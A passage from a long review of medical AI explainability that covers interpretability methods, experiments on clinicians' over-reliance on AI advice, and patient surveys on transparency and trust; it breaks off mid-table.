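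Single numbers in the list are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the whole list h as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a direction, usually called a feature, and each z measures how active that feature is. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct h accurately while keeping almost every z at zero. A person or another language model then labels each feature by reading the passages that activate it most, so the label is an interpretation and can be wrong.

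Finding a concept in the activations doesn't show that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers subtract a feature's contribution from the activations, or add more of it, and see whether the output changes. This is a removal test done inside the model, so it leaves no gap in the patient's story.

### A diagnosis traced step by step

Anthropic applied these ideas to its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the model the case of a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked which one other symptom to check for, and the model answered "visual disturbances".

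That is a sensible question if the doctor suspects preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but the case never mentions the condition. To find out whether the model had nevertheless represented it, the researchers:

1. built a replacement model that imitates the original using 30 million features, with correction terms wherever the imitation fell short;
2. traced which features had contributed to the answer, and drew the result as an attribution graph;
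3. grouped features with related meanings, such as those for preeclampsia;
4. suppressed a group in the original model and checked whether the answer changed as the graph predicted.

In the graph, features for the woman's pregnancy and symptoms activated features for preeclampsia, which activated features for its other signs, including visual problems. Pregnancy contributed most, followed by blood pressure. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, an alternative diagnosis, were also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of those disorders.

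This is much stronger evidence than a written explanation because the intervention changed the answer as the graph predicted. It could show a physician that pregnancy counted for more than the liver results, a difference the model's written rationale doesn't mention.

In a less clear case, a 45-year-old man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. It wrote a long rationale about heart attacks and related conditions, but the features for those conditions received only weak input from any of his symptoms. The researchers could not tell whether the model had weighed one diagnosis against another.

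Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". The examples they published are successes, and even these cover only a small fraction of what happened in the model. They add that the medical study does not justify trusting a model's answers without human experts, and that a safety audit using their method would be quite likely to miss something important.

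### Clinical models in 2026

Later studies have tested these methods on larger sets of medical cases. Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, used 8,617 hospital discharge notes that professional coders had labelled by diagnosis. They grouped the labels into 17 broad categories, such as circulatory disease, and searched 11 open-weight models for a direction corresponding to each category.

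The researchers found the categories in every model. In the five Qwen models, the best single feature ranked a note from the right category above another note 80% to 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then asked each model to choose the category of a note and added the matching direction to its activations. In one Qwen model, this raised the probability of the correct answer from 37.6% to 44.5%. About 4.4 percentage points of the gain remained after they subtracted the effect of random directions.

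Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that all 11 models use these concepts to decide. The evidence is good for the Qwen models but weaker for the six from Google's Gemma family, whose gains ranged from 0.1 to 1.9 points. In two of the six, the matching direction did no better than random ones. The categories are also too broad for most audits. Lisinopril treats high blood pressure, so a feature for circulatory disease would probably be active throughout Ruth's renewal and would not show whether the agent had considered her kidneys.

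*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (Mu and Chen, 2026) comes closer to what an auditor needs. The paper's classifiers use discharge notes from intensive care patients to predict who will die within 30 days. A sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features, of which 64 are active for any token, breaks the classifiers' activations down into concepts. For each note, the software estimates how much removing each concept would change the prediction, and lists the most important concepts. Palliative care and acute kidney failure raised the predicted risk, and walking independently lowered it.

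Mu and Chen checked the estimates on 30 notes by removing the concepts one by one. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.976, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so the list faithfully shows which features mattered. The accuracy of the features' labels is less certain, because a language model wrote them and no clinician checked them. One feature that strongly lowered the predicted risk was labelled "discharge mentions", and an auditor would want to know whether it reflects patients' health or hospital wording.

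The researchers also tried to improve the model by training it with the features for formatting and similar artefacts suppressed. In one configuration, the chance that the classifier ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived rose from 83.2% to 85.8%, though in some others it fell slightly. All the notes came from one institution, and the classifiers are far smaller than the language models behind agents.

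Sadanandan and Behzadan found a feature in MedGemma-4B that responds to how formally a question is phrased. It was highly active for "Is there radiographic evidence of cardiomegaly?" and nearly inactive for "Does this show a big heart?", and the model was more likely to answer no when the feature was active. Removing the feature's effect restored the original answer in 23 of 158 cases where rewording had reversed it. Switching the feature off for all questions reduced reversals from 15.6% to 10.8% and accuracy from 78.2% to 76.9%. Rewriting each question in a standard form reduced reversals less, to 12.4%, but it also lowered accuracy less and required no access to the model's internals.

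### Knowing about an error without being able to correct it

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether researchers can use a model's internal information to correct its mistakes. They gave 400 patient cases to Qwen 2.5 7B, of which 144 contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model's answers flagged 65 of the hazards, or 45%. But a probe of its activations ranked a hazardous case above a harmless one 98.2% of the time, so the activations seemed to contain information about hazards that the answers didn't reflect.

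Those figures probably overstate the gap. The two percentages measure different things, and a better method of reading the model's answers raised its detection rate from 45% to 73%. The set of cases may also have helped the probe. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that could tell only who wrote each case would score about 83%.

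The attempts at correction mostly failed. Basu and colleagues found 3,695 sparse-autoencoder features associated with hazards, but increasing the 20 strongest changed none of the model's decisions. Their autoencoder was trained on about 63,000 tokens, compared with about 410 million for Mu and Chen's, so a better-trained one might have had more effect. The most successful method, which pushed the activations towards those of correctly flagged cases, fixed 19 of 79 missed hazards but undid 4 of 65 correct detections. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) similarly reports that researchers could detect medical models' errors from the activations but could not correct them by adding a fixed direction.

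A probe could still be useful for flagging suspicious cases for human review, which Basu and colleagues suggest instead of trying to repair the answer. Suppose 20 of 1,000 renewals are unsafe, and a probe catches 18 of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the 980 safe ones. A physician would review 67 cases (18 + 49) instead of 1,000. The operator would have to measure those rates on its own patients, since a probe that had learned writing style would be useless there.

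### What an auditor could do today

The methods need different kinds of access:

| Method | What the auditor needs | What it can cover in an agent's run |
|---|---|---|
| Changing inputs, including blank images | Permission to query the model | Any step, with repeated runs |
| Shapley values | Permission to query the model, and background data | Decisions based on a short list of inputs |
| Gradient maps and Grad-CAM | The model's weights | One output about one image at a time |
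| Probes and known features | The weights, and directions found for that model | Every token |
| Attribution graphs | The weights, and a trained replacement model | One token per graph |

A hospital that reaches a commercial model over the internet can normally use only the first two. For the others, it would need the vendor's cooperation or an open-weight model that it runs itself. Casper and colleagues (2024), cited by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, argue that auditors who can only query a model cannot diagnose the root causes of its failures. Queries can still reveal many of those failures, as the blank-image test shows.

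Access to a model's weights is of limited use without tools made for that model. For one of the medical models, Vaidyanathan and colleagues had to use a dictionary made for its parent model, and they warn that the medical model's poor results may be due to the dictionary. An operator that updates its agent should therefore check that directions found in the old version still work in the new one.

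If the weights and the full text of a case survive, an investigator can recalculate the activations by feeding the text back through the model. The model doesn't have to generate the text again, so this avoids the randomness that complicates an ordinary replay. It also requires less storage than saving the activations. At two bytes per number, Qwen 2.5 7B produces about 200 kilobytes of activations per token, or a gigabyte for a run of 5,000 tokens.

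In *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, Gigiu (2025) proposes filing feature scores and heat maps in the hazard logs and safety cases that England's health service already requires, and monitoring the scores and maps for changes after deployment. The only worked example is a simulated sepsis alarm. A shift in the scores could be a useful early warning, but filing an explanation as safety evidence makes sense only if someone has tested its faithfulness for that model.

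The most practical use for an agent is to track a few known concepts through the whole run. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tracked their 17 directions through texts of up to 2,000 tokens, and the signal for the correct category stayed above the average of all 17 throughout. Sadanandan and Behzadan's intervention on one feature added about 12 milliseconds to each pass through the model, less than 2% of the running time. If a patient told a renewal agent that she "takes something" for her knee, a monitor might detect a painkiller feature even if the agent had entered "none" under interacting drugs. If the monitor detected nothing, that would prove little, because the dictionary might lack the right feature.

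Attribution graphs take so long to read that they are practical for only a few moments in an agent's work. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person usually needs one or two hours to understand a graph, plus time for follow-up experiments. If an agent wrote 1,000 tokens, reading a graph for each would take at least 1,000 hours. An auditor might instead choose four decisions: which database to query, what to ask, what to enter on the form and whether to renew. She could expect a satisfying account of one of them, given the 2025 success rate of one in four. The method also treats the model's attention as fixed, so the graphs would not explain why the agent looked at one line of Ruth's fill history and ignored another.

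## Experiments with clinicians who are shown explanations

Critics and defenders of explainable AI disagree about whether explanations help clinicians catch more of a system's errors, and researchers have now tested this on several hundred working clinicians. Explanations have often made clinicians more likely to agree with a system, but have rarely made them much better at noticing its errors. The legal idea of independent review rests on the assumption that clinicians can notice these errors.

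### What to measure

An experiment testing whether an explanation helps patients has to measure how often clinicians follow correct advice and how often they reject incorrect advice, because a questionnaire about trust records only their attitudes.

Suppose an AI advises on 100 cases and is right in 80. Suppose also, for simplicity, that a clinician who rejects wrong advice always finds the right answer.

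| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 80) | 76 | 79 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 20) | 14 | 18 |
| All advice followed | 90 | 97 |
| Correct decisions | 76 + 6 = 82 | 79 + 2 = 81 |

When the clinicians see explanations, they follow the AI's advice more often, both when it is right and when it is wrong. This gains them three correct decisions but loses them four, so they make one more mistake overall. Researchers who reported only trust or agreement would count this as a success.

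The outcome also depends on how often the AI is right. If the same clinicians kept the same habits with an AI that was right in 90 of 100 cases, the explanations would add about 3.4 correct decisions and remove 2. These effects cancel out when the AI is right about 84% of the time. Average accuracy can therefore rise even though clinicians have become worse at catching errors.

Agreement with right advice is hard to interpret too, because the clinician may have known the answer already. Some researchers therefore ask for an answer before and after showing the advice, which lets them calculate two rates:

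- **Relative AI reliance** is how often clinicians who were wrong switch to the AI's right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance** is how often clinicians who were right keep their answer when the AI is wrong.

Ideally, clinicians would follow all of an AI's correct advice and reject all of its incorrect advice. Some studies cannot measure how often clinicians reject incorrect advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, so it could not have detected over-reliance.

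Over-reliance can be severe even without explanations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

### Deliberately biased advice

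*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the patients' chest X-rays and test results, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

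Each clinician was to see two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions. Three of the six used a reasonably accurate model, and the other three used models the researchers had trained to be biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The researchers randomly chose 226 of the clinicians to also see heat maps of the X-ray regions behind each prediction.

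Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The predictions changed it as follows:

| Advice | Change in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heat maps restored only 2.3 of the points of accuracy that clinicians lost when using the biased model (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). This result doesn't rule out a useful benefit, but even a benefit of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians about 4 points less accurate than they were without AI.

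These heat maps did contain a warning, because for patients over 80 they highlighted areas of low bone density, which is irrelevant to pneumonia. To use the warning, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted areas were bone, work out that the model was probably responding to age, and discount a prediction that might still be right. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation itself and what it is communicating.

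### More confidence, similar accuracy

A heat map shows where a model found something but not what it found. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that shows both. It looks for characteristics that dermatologists use, such as grey patterns, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. The explanation lists the characteristics it found and outlines each one on the image.

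In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images of melanomas and harmless moles, first alone, then with the AI's diagnoses, and finally with the diagnoses plus explanations. Balanced accuracy is the average of their accuracy on melanomas and their accuracy on moles.

| | Alone | With AI | With AI and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
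| Agreement when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Seeing the AI's diagnoses alone improved the clinicians' accuracy by about six points. Adding explanations improved it by less than one more point, which could easily be chance (P = 0.34). Yet the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by about 12%, and their trust in the AI by about 18%. Their agreement with the AI's wrong diagnoses rose by 4.8 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 10.9, so it is uncertain whether the explanations increased over-reliance. All the clinicians went through the phases in the same order, so practice may account for some of the changes.

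The clinicians had some reason to trust the AI more, because its balanced accuracy on its test images was 81%, higher than theirs. In the third phase, the system also showed how certain it was, but the clinicians trusted its uncertain diagnoses as much as its confident ones, with average trust scores of 6.96 and 6.95.

The overall correlation between experience and benefit was weak, at 0.2. Clinicians who regularly took part in scientific discussions about this kind of imaging gained more from explanations than from plain diagnoses. Those who rarely did such imaging had the highest accuracy with plain diagnoses and lost the most when explanations were added.

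Other imaging studies report small effects. In the eye-tracking study *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists were 2.8 percentage points more accurate with an explainable AI than with a standard one, a statistically significant difference. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI's predictions and 88.5% when a heat map was added. The gain from the heat map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

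### Language models that give their reasons

A language model can give its reasons in sentences, which a physician might check against the case more easily than a coloured patch on an image. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. All of them diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and one or more scans. One group had no AI. The other three each received advice from GPT-4 in a different format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

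The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 points higher than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

The figures for wrong advice do not fit that conclusion well. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it 30.4% of the time if they saw its reasoning. If they saw the diagnosis with little explanation, they followed it 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether that explanation was correct. They also do not seem to have checked the reasoning closely, since they followed correct diagnoses in 90.8% of cases when the reasoning was correct and in 94.0% when it was not.

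Some of the gain probably came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis, and one more correct case can add up to five percentage points to a group's accuracy. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for the model's correctness. But the reasoning had no significant effect in the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, although limiting the comparison to those cases makes a real effect harder to detect.

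The list of five diagnoses led to the most over-reliance, with radiologists who saw it accepting a wrong first choice in 63.3% to 80.0% of cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete, so readers stop thinking of diagnoses not on it. Durán and Jongsma's proposal that a system rank several treatments for the patient could have the same drawback.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of over-reliance on AI, conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy assessed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant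 errors. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, and the group exposed to errors did significantly worse. The course evidently did not fully protect the physicians from these errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

Showing clinicians more of a model's reasoning may not protect them from its mistakes. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians first saw a model's answer and later its chain of thought. When the answer was misleading, the chain of thought did not reduce its effect on them, although the estimates are very imprecise. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Umerenkov and colleagues in which written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained nontrivial errors.

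### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

Many medical agents cite documents so that physicians can check their claims. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested an agent that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, and searches again if it judges that it hasn't found enough. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw the agent's choice with the passages it cited, marked whether each passage supported that choice, and could then change their answer.

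Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Whether they changed their minds depended heavily on how they had judged the citations:

| | Wrong physicians who adopted right advice | Right physicians who resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |
| At least one citation seemed supportive | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
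| No citation seemed supportive | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When physicians thought a passage supported a wrong answer, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. A passage can be about the right disease and drug but lack the fact needed to answer the question.

Twenty-three cases is a small sample, and the study did not assign citations at random. Physicians marked the passages after seeing the agent's answer, so some may already have been persuaded by it and read the passages generously. The study also had no group that saw the answer without citations. It found a strong association between apparent support and over-reliance, but showing that citations cause over-reliance would require an experiment that varied them.

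### Reviewing an agent's work

In all these experiments, the clinician examined the case and the AI advised. A physician supervising an agent has a different job, because the agent has already talked to the patient and drafted the decision. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) studied this arrangement at Google with the agent g-AMIE.

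The agent interviews a patient by text but is not allowed to offer a diagnosis or treatment. A second agent checks each reply for either before the patient sees it. After the interview, the system writes a structured note with the patient's account, the measurable findings, an assessment and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician reads both alongside the full transcript, edits them, and approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

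Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants conducted the same interviews under the same restrictions. The reviewing physicians, who did not know who had conducted each interview, accepted 93.3% of g-AMIE's messages, with or without edits, compared with 80% of the early-career physicians'. Reviewing took about 40% less time than physicians had spent on full consultations by text in an earlier study. g-AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was right in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the early-career physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

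The review itself did little to improve g-AMIE's diagnoses. Independent physicians compared the notes before and after editing, and their percentages imply that the edits made the diagnoses better in 4 of the 60 scenarios and worse in 13. They also judged that the reviewers had not edited the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of cases. Disagreement among doctors may explain part of this, and the reviewers had no special training for the task. Vedadi and colleagues also point out that edits to good work are more likely to make it worse, because of regression to the mean.

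Reviewers consistently caught invented details, according to a qualitative analysis. They needed the transcript to check g-AMIE's notes. One note omitted the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, and the note's argument that an inflamed gallbladder was less likely would have seemed coherent to a physician who hadn't read the transcript.

The explanations also added to reviewers' work. g-AMIE's notes were much longer than the clinicians', and reviewers who were interviewed said that reading and editing notes took considerable effort. Reviewers often deleted the agent's justification for its list of diagnoses.

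The experiment had no version without justifications, and the researchers did not plant errors in the notes, so it can't show whether the justifications helped reviewers catch errors. It also did not measure fatigue over a working day. If a consultation takes 20 minutes and a review takes 12, a physician can handle 40 patients in eight hours instead of 24. She would then spend the whole day looking for occasional errors in mostly correct notes, and no experiment described here tested how well people do that after seven hours of it.

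Later evidence on time is mixed. In a 2025 trial that *AI Consilium* summarises, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers pilots in which AI drafted replies to patients' messages. Clinicians used few of the drafts, had to edit nearly all of those they used, and did not consistently save time, though many felt less burdened.

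### Where explanations help

Explanations seem most useful when they point to evidence that a clinician can check. In the citation study, three physicians rated the passages for each of 192 questions. The agent was right in 92.9% of the cases where most of the physicians found a supporting passage and in 65.8% of the others, so the lack of a supporting passage was a warning that the answer might be wrong. The presence of one was much weaker evidence that the answer was right. Those percentages correspond to 24 wrong answers, and 11 of them came with a passage that most physicians considered supportive. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing designs that flag a weak search, or that distinguish a source that proves the answer from one that only matches the topic.

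Showing uncertainty can also help, if it is prominent and specific to the case. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. The physicians assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The second group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light, which the researchers calculated from the judgements of three other language models. The second group scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

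The signal showed physicians where to look harder, which may be why it worked better than many explanations even though it did not explain ChatGPT's reasoning. The trial doesn't separate the effect of the lights from that of the benchmark figure. A green light would also mislead physicians whenever the other models made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

Explanations are also more likely to help when checking an answer is quicker than working it out. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. If the agent handling Ruth's renewal told a physician "no kidney test in the data I received", the physician could open the chart and find the recent result in under a minute. A paragraph on why lisinopril suits Ruth would take longer to read and would not mention the missing test. Carefully checking an answer about a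 chest X-ray may mean reading the whole image again, which a busy radiologist has good reason to skip.

### From written cases to a busy clinic

Nearly all of this evidence comes from vignettes, which are short written cases with known answers. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested voice-based advice during simulated visits. It notes that most randomised studies of language models have used static cases or structured tasks. In a consultation, physicians are still collecting facts when the advice arrives.

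A vignette also supplies the relevant facts, so it can't test whether a clinician would notice that one was missing, as Ruth's physician would have to.

Clinicians could do better in practice than in these studies. They can examine the patient, telephone a colleague or look something up, whereas participants in the citation study were told not to consult anyone or anything else. g-AMIE's reviewers complained that they could not contact the patient directly. Clinicians are also responsible for real patients, which may make them more careful. The low use of drafted replies suggests that some ignore an AI's work altogether.

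Clinicians could also do worse in practice than in these experiments. The citation study took each physician 20 to 30 minutes, and Spitzer's radiologists had no maximum time limit. Errors were unusually common in several experiments. Half of the recommendations in the traffic-light trial were wrong, as were 12 of the last 40 suggestions in the mammography study. People who keep encountering errors may stay more alert than a physician who approves hundreds of sound renewals.

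Rare errors are also hard to study in a working clinic. The citation study's estimate of resistance to wrong advice came from 48 decisions. If an agent made a mistake in 1% of renewals, physicians would have to review about 4,800 renewals to see 48 mistakes, and someone would have to identify each mistake independently. Agreement rates, like those of the reviewing physicians in Utah, don't measure how many errors reviewers catch. An operator could measure this sooner by adding invented requests with known faults to the physicians' queue and blocking any approved ones before they reached a pharmacy.

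## What patients want to know and what earns their trust

Most patients can't check an agent's answer against a chart or medical training, as clinicians sometimes can, so their trust depends more on what the operator tells them and on how the answer reads. Researchers have asked patients what they want to know, asked them to choose between systems, and measured how they respond to right and wrong advice. The results often conflict, sometimes within the same group of people.

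### What patients say they want

Most Americans want to know when their care involves AI. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026, and 72% said it was extremely or very important for a provider to tell them. Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, break the answers down by task:

| Task for AI | Provider should tell me | No need to tell me |
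|---|---|---|
| Make a diagnosis | 81% | 10% |
| Explain lab results | 80% | 11% |
| Take notes during an appointment | 72% | 18% |
| Order prescription refills from a pharmacy | 64% | 25% |
| Schedule an appointment | 56% | 33% |

Pew treats refills as office administration, but an agent that decides whether Ruth should keep taking a drug does something closer to diagnosis. The 64% may therefore understate how many people would want to know about it. Few patients have this information now. Only 16% said a provider had used AI in their care, and 46% were not sure.

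People are much less willing to let AI act without a doctor. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 60% of people in the same survey were uncomfortable with AI being used for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, radiology patients rated AI's usefulness and safety at 3.4 on a scale from 1 (oppose) to 5 (favour), but autonomous use at 1.9.

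Patients can still take an AI's advice seriously. *Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians coexists with high willingness* surveyed men whose doctors were monitoring their prostate cancer instead of treating it. None would fully accept an AI's recommendation to start treatment, but only 4.5% would reject it outright. Most often, they would consider it and then consult a provider or do their own research. With Ruth's agent, that consultation or research happens only if she does it herself.

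These attitudes depend on the question and change over time. Thompson (2026), in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, reports that most Americans are comfortable with AI contributing to decisions about their care as long as human oversight remains. That condition probably explains much of the difference from Pew's result. In a January 2026 poll by SSRS, a survey company, 42% of adults were open to AI in their care, down from 52% in 2024. Yet KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that the share using AI at least monthly for health information had risen from about 17% to 29% in two years. People may feel differently about a chatbot they choose to consult than about software their doctor uses. Neither poll can predict what an individual patient such as Ruth will do when her tablets run out.

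### When explanation costs accuracy

Surveys rarely make people give up one benefit to get another, but van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) did in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, using two citizens' juries, groups of ordinary people who hear evidence on a policy question before voting on it. In February 2019, 18 jurors in Manchester and 18 in Coventry spent five days questioning expert witnesses and discussing four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and judging whether an offender would reoffend.

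For each use, jurors chose between three systems. They also said how important it was for the person affected to receive an explanation. The table shows the number of jurors out of 36:

| | Stroke | Kidney | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation, less accurate than human experts | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Partial explanation, as accurate as experts | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
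| Almost no explanation, more accurate than experts | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |
| Called an explanation very or fairly important | 10 | 13 | 24 | 26 |

In the kidney case, 13 jurors called an explanation important, but only three voted for a system that would provide even a partial one. A survey that covered only importance would not have shown this difference.

Jurors thought patients mainly needed the right result. One said of the kidney match, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won." Others pointed out that stroke patients seldom ask how doctors made the diagnosis. A rejected job applicant, by contrast, can use the reasons to do better next time. In the criminal justice case, jurors doubted that software could make such a complicated judgement. The medical cases were the only ones in which they asked who would be responsible for a mistake.

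The witnesses may have contributed to the contrast between medicine and the other fields. In the medical cases, a patient waiting for a kidney and a stroke charity's support worker spoke for the people affected. In the other two cases, the witnesses were people who would use the systems, such as recruitment staff. Jurors were also choosing a system for a public service rather than deciding whether to follow its advice.

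The exercise assumed that making a system explainable makes it less accurate. Van der Veer and colleagues accept that simple models are sometimes just as accurate, as Rudin argues. A page of rules might handle routine renewals as well as a neural network, in which case the juries' votes would be no reason to deny Ruth an explanation.

### Why choice experiments disagree

In a choice experiment, people repeatedly choose between invented options, and researchers use the choices to work out how much each feature matters. Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) gave 1,027 Danish adults 12 choices each in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. Each time, participants could choose one of three hospital AI systems or reject them all.

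| Feature | Share of total importance |
|---|---|
| Whether a physician is responsible for the decision | 46.8% |
| How well someone can explain the decision | 27.3% |
| Whether anyone has tested the system for discrimination | 14.8% |
| How well the system performs | 6.6% |
| Whether it diagnoses or plans treatment | 3.0% |
| How severe the disease is | 1.5% |

This seems to contradict the juries, since explanation counts for four times as much as performance, but a feature's importance depends on the distance between the best and worst versions on offer. The explanations offered to the Danish respondents ranged from none to one as good as a physician's, and that difference changed a system's average score by 1.9 points. Performance ranged only from equal to a physician's to "significantly better", a difference of 0.6 points. Ploug and colleagues left out worse systems because they thought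 hospitals unlikely to adopt them, and say that including them would probably have changed the weights.

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, did include AI systems that performed worse than a general practitioner. They asked 3,000 US adults to imagine that an AI would diagnose a rash from a photograph, and to choose one visit from each of six pairs. The AI's performance affected their choices most. An AI better than a specialist raised the chance that someone chose a visit by 32.5 percentage points, compared with one worse than a general practitioner. A clinician's presence raised it by 18.4 points.

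The two studies disagree much less when compared over the same range of AI performance. In the American study, an AI as good as a general practitioner added 19.1 points over a worse one, and an AI better than a specialist added 32.5. The difference between those two levels is 13.4 points, less than a clinician's presence added. In both countries, once the AI was as good as an ordinary doctor, people cared more about having a physician involved than about further gains in performance.

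The American study did not include explanations among the features it tested, so we can't compare their effect with that of the others, but it did test sources of extrinsic trust. FDA approval and certification by the Mayo Clinic each added 11.1 points, and certification by the local hospital added 7.8. Telling people that the developers had trained the AI on representative data added 11.9 points over saying nothing. Admitting that the data came disproportionately from white, male and wealthy people made no significant difference from saying nothing, so an operator may lose little by being honest about such a flaw.

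Dermatology patients surveyed by Haggenmüller and colleagues gave explainability more weight than accuracy (26.6% against 20.6%), in contrast to the result of the rash experiment. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, which compares that survey with the juries, concludes that preferences depend heavily on context. None of these studies gives operators a fixed rule for how much accuracy to trade for explanation.

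### Judging right and wrong answers

What people prefer is a separate matter from whether they can tell good advice from bad. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took patients' questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online medical service, and had GPT-3, a model from 2020, answer the same questions. Four physicians graded GPT-3's answers. Then 96 lay people each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them:

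| Answer written by | Called valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | Understood the answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 | 3.97 |
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 | 4.58 |
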